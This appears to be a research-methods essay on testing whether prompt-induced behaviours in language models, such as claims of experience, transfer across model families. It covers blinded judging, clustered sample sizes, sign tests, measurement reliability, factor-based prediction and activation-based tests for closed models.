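Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them or which prompt it received. This is hard to ensure, because an answer full of "focus" and "presence" reveals the prompt. Blinding matters because a biased judge, like the lenient ones in the jailbreak experiments, can make an effect seem to transfer everywhere. If the judge wrongly counts 30% of mystical answers and 2% of plain ones as claims of experience, any prompt that makes models write mystically will appear to have a 28-point effect in every family.

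Using several judges helps only if they don't share the same bias, so people need to check a sample from every condition and every family. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026), the annotators didn't know which family an item favoured, but they were language models. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three models as judges and had people check 200 answers. The human scores correlated at 0.85 with the judges' median. But all 200 answers came from open models, and the judges agreed less about closed ones, with correlations between pairs of judges of 0.44 to 0.62, compared with 0.70 to 0.79 for open models. Part of that gap may arise because the closed models' answers varied less, but a human check of those answers would have been more useful.

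Missing answers can also distort the comparison. In the part of the study that described the user, Gemini gave usable ratings for only 59% of the prompts, and it more often failed to answer when the user seemed conservative. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues excluded Gemini from that analysis. A preregistered rule for handling missing answers prevents researchers from choosing whichever method gives the better result.

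### Four explanations and what each predicts

If the effect survives all this, it has transferred. To find out why, researchers need predictions on which the possible explanations disagree. The last column applies them to the self-referential prompt:

| Explanation | Distinct prediction | For the self-referential prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-following | People who read the prompt can predict its effect, and asking for the opposite works just as well | A prompt in the same style that asks for a report of emptiness produces one |
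| Shared training text | The effect depends on how familiar the theme is | An invented mental exercise that resembles no known meditation has a much smaller effect |
| Scoring artefact | The effect depends on the judge, the question or the answer format | Models also say "yes" when asked whether they lack experiences |
| Shared internal structure | Prompts that readers consider unrelated rise and fall together in the same pattern in every family | Models that respond unusually strongly to this prompt also respond strongly to the same seemingly unrelated prompts |

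These explanations can all be partly true. Shared text may have produced shared structure, and several families may follow instructions through the same internal process. The fourth row therefore has to mean something more specific than that all the models can read the prompt. One way to separate it from the first is to ask people to forecast the effect of every prompt from its text alone. Any agreement between families that these forecasts predict needs no further explanation.

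Scoring artefacts are easy to underestimate because models from different makers often share habits unrelated to the question. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 models and concluded, in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, that their answers reflect response bias more than traits. A model that tends to agree with every statement will look outgoing on one questionnaire and shy on another.

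Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, found a similar problem in a betting task. The models classified strings of letters and then bet one or two sweets on being right, and 37 of the 54 always made the same bet. This apparent shared attitude to risk was mostly a preference for a label. When the researchers relabelled the bets A and B and tried both assignments, 30 of the 51 models they retested chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for.

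The same study shows why agreement on the direction of an effect is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. In one task, people and models judged whether a letter matched the one two steps back. Both made more false matches when the letter had appeared recently in a different position. But the models also accepted 33% of ordinary wrong letters, compared with 7% for people. Hou and colleagues conclude that the shared effect does not establish a shared mechanism, and the same caution applies when two model families show the same effect.

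### What 350 trials are worth

Berg and colleagues ran 50 trials per condition on each of seven models, which makes 350 trials per condition. Trials on one model tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than trials on 350 different models would. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two trials on the same model are no more alike than trials on different models, and 1 if they are always identical. With *n* models and *m* trials on each,

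effective sample size = *nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The formula is common in biology. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions* gives the example of 20 heart cells from each of 10 animals, which at a ρ of 0.5 are worth about 19 independent cells. With the same ρ, the 350 trials are worth

350 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) = 350 / 25.5 ≈ 14

Running 5,000 trials on each model instead of 50 would still give 14. Testing 14 models with 50 trials each would give about 27.

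Comparing each model with its own control removes some of the problem, because a model's general tendency to talk about experience cancels out. What remains is variation in the effect itself. Suppose the true effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 20 points, and 50 trials per condition measure each model's effect to within about 10 points. The standard error of the average over seven models is then

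√((20² + 10²) / 7) ≈ 8.5 points

With 5,000 trials per condition, it falls only to 7.6, while doubling the number of models lowers it to 6.0. Ignoring this kind of clustering can make a result look much more certain than it is. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

Models from the same maker are related too, so the seven models are really three families. The sign test is a simple way to analyse so few. If a prompt has no consistent effect, each family is about equally likely to move in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability that all of them move in the predicted direction by chance is

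(1/2)<sup>3</sup> = 0.125 for three families and (1/2)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.031 for five

Three families can therefore never reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, however large the effects are. Five can, but only if all five agree. To allow for one exception, the researchers need eight families, since the probability that at least seven of eight agree by chance is 0.035. The source families don't count, because the researchers chose a prompt that worked on them. If one of five held-out families learned its behaviour from another, the five count as only four, and the probability that they all agree by chance rises to 0.063.

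The test can also miss a real effect. If a prompt moves 80% of all families in the predicted direction, all five families in a random sample will move that way only about a third of the time. Lin advises treating comparisons of fewer than five independent models only as descriptions of those models. With only GPT, Claude and Gemini, it would make more sense to test many different prompts on each and draw conclusions only about those three.

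Anyone claiming transfer should report results for each model family separately, because averages can hide disagreement between families. In one of Vera Zúñiga's tests, text with a lot of markup raised the score in 7 of 18 cases and ordinary prose did so in 3 of 18, which was enough to meet the preregistered criterion. But the pattern held in two of the three models and was reversed in the third, so Vera Zúñiga rejected the pooled result.

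### Unreliable measurements

Some of the predictions above concern correlations, such as whether the models that respond most to one prompt also respond most to another. Noise weakens a correlation. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that isn't noise, and for two measurements *A* and *B*,

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *A* × reliability of *B*)

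If both reliabilities are 0.6, two perfectly related effects have an expected correlation of only √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.6. An observed correlation of 0.45 then suggests a true one of about 0.75. The squared correlation, which Chlenski and colleagues report, would be at most about 0.36 even if the two effects were perfectly related. In a small sample, the observed value can exceed these limits by chance.

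Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the trials into random halves and correlating the effects measured in each. If the halves correlate at 0.43, the full data have a reliability of 2 × 0.43 / (1 + 0.43) ≈ 0.6. Extra trials increase reliability because they make the estimate of each model's effect more precise.

Induced effects are usually less reliable than the rates from which they are calculated. Suppose the rates under the test prompt and under the control each have a reliability of 0.8, vary equally across models and correlate at 0.6. The difference between them has a reliability of only

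(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

The difference between two rates can be less reliable than either rate because subtraction removes much of what they have in common but keeps the noise from both. Hou and colleagues analysed the structure of plain task scores partly because differences between conditions are often unreliable. Their scores had reliabilities of at least 0.87, except on the betting task, where reliability was 0.52. A study of induced effects will need many more trials per model to reach similar reliability.

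### A black-box test for shared structure

Several lines of research predict model scores from a few underlying factors. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) proposes that a small set of capabilities determines a model's performance on many tasks, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into those capabilities. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), that work reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three components, and these predicted the models' results on other, more complex tasks.

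Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Fewer than a quarter of the possible scores were available. Even so, two factors predicted withheld scores best, and a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted its other scores with a median error of about 4 points.

The same approach could be applied to induced effects. This combination is a proposal rather than an established method. The researchers would make a table with a row for each model, a column for each prompt and the induced effect in each cell. They would set one family aside, fit the factors to the rest, and measure the effects of a few prompts on the missing family. The predicted effect of any other prompt *p* on that family is then

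*a*<sub>p</sub> + *u*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>p1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>p2</sub> + …

where *a*<sub>p</sub> is the prompt's average effect on the other families and *v*<sub>p1</sub> is how strongly the prompt depends on the first factor. Both come from the other families. Only *u*<sub>1</sub>, the new model's position on that factor, comes from its own few results.

Here is an example with one factor, in percentage points:

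| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect on the other families | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Dependence on the factor | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Held-out family, measured first | 42 | 18 | | |
| Prediction from the factor | | | 22 | −2 |
| Prediction from the average | | | 10 | 10 |
| Held-out family, measured afterwards | | | 20 | 1 |

Prompt A is 12 points above its average and B is 12 below, so *u*<sub>1</sub> is 12. This predicts 22 for C and −2 for D. The factor's predictions are off by 2 and 3 points, while the averages are off by 10 and 9. Knowing how the new family responds to A and B therefore made the predictions for C and D much more accurate.

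The first baseline should be the average, because even without any factors it can predict the effect of a prompt that works everywhere. The second should multiply the average by the new model's overall responsiveness, since some models follow instructions more closely than others. The third should be the readers' forecasts. If the factors predict better than all three baselines, that would be evidence that the families share a pattern of responses that isn't obvious from the prompts.

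Psychologists face a related problem when they give one questionnaire to different populations. Measurement invariance means that the questions measure the same thing in each population. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes a weaker form, metric invariance, in which the answer to a given question depends equally strongly on the underlying trait in every population, but average answers and noise may differ. The proposed test makes a similar assumption by using the same values of *v* for the held-out family. If the predictions fail despite reliable measurements, a likely reason is that the prompts' effects depend on different things in that family.

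Work on benchmark scores suggests several ways a transfer test could succeed misleadingly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one version of each model and benchmark because near-duplicates would have made prediction trivially easy. Paraphrases of one prompt would do the same in a table of effects, so the prompts measured first should differ in kind from those predicted later. For a similar reason, *One Capability or Many?* (2026) repeats its analysis with each base model counted once. Differences in general ability could also mislead. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's first factor mostly ranked the models from weak to strong, and a factor that did the same for induced effects would show only that better models follow prompts better. Researchers should remove differences in ability, size and release date before they fit anything.

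Factors that describe a set of models well don't necessarily predict the scores of a new family. In the closest precedent for holding out families, Hou and colleagues left out each of 23 families in turn and predicted its score on each of 13 tasks from its scores on the other 12. Statistical tests found two dimensions in the scores, but adding the second reduced the prediction error by only 3.2%, with an interval from −1.5% to 15.7%, so it may not have helped at all. Grouping the tasks by the ability they were designed to measure did no better.

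A failure to find transfer would be just as easy to misread. Hou and colleagues simulated 100 tables in which tasks grouped about as strongly as they do in people. Comparing the true grouping with random groupings detected it in 97 tables, but the interval for the gain in prediction excluded zero in only 26. Anyone planning a test on induced effects should first simulate a table with realistic noise and a shared factor of realistic size, and check that the analysis detects the factor.

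### From an open model to a closed one

A factor test uses only outputs, so even a successful one can't show which internal steps produce the pattern. Researchers can use open models to make a more specific prediction. Suppose they find two prompts, A and B, that each raise a behaviour by 60 points in several open families. They swap activations and establish that A works mainly through a certain direction and B mostly doesn't. They then find a sentence, C, that pushes activations back along that direction when added to a prompt. In the open models, adding C cuts the effect of A to 15 points but the effect of B only to 55.

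If a closed model uses the same mechanism, C should weaken A much more than B there too. The researchers can test this by counting answers, without token probabilities. The quantity to preregister is

(rate with A − rate with A and C) − (rate with B − rate with B and C)

which is 45 − 5 = 40 points in the open models. The control rates cancel out. With 200 runs for each of the four prompts, its standard error is at most 7 points, so a predicted difference of at least 20 points is easy to detect. Predicting the exact size would be unwise, because the political wording effects had the same direction in closed models but very different sizes.

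The researchers should first try the test on a held-out open model family, where they can check both the counts and the activations. This would show how often the pattern in the counts corresponds to the proposed mechanism. If the pattern often appears in open models that use a different mechanism, finding it in Claude would be weak evidence that Claude uses the proposed one.

Readers should also forecast the result from the text of the three prompts. C might simply contradict A, in which case any model that follows instructions would show the pattern. With those checks in place, the possible results for the closed model are fairly easy to interpret:

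| Result in the closed model | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| C weakens A much more than B, and readers didn't expect it | Evidence for the proposed mechanism |
| C weakens A much more than B, as readers expected | Instruction-following is enough to explain it |
| C weakens A and B about equally, or B more | Evidence against the proposed mechanism |
| A or B has little effect, or either is close to 100% | The test can't be carried out on this model |

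The third result is evidence against a shared mechanism only if C works at all in the closed model, so the researchers also need to test C on a separate prompt where it has a known effect. Even then, the result would be evidence only against the mechanism they specified, since the two models could share a different one.

One set of three prompts might give the predicted result for some unrelated reason, so the plan should include several sets with different wording and subjects. With ten independent sets, at least nine would give the predicted result by chance only about 1% of the time. Suppose eight or nine sets did so in each held-out open family, but only five or six did in the closed model. That would be strong evidence that the closed model produces the behaviour in some other way, even if A and B had transferred perfectly.
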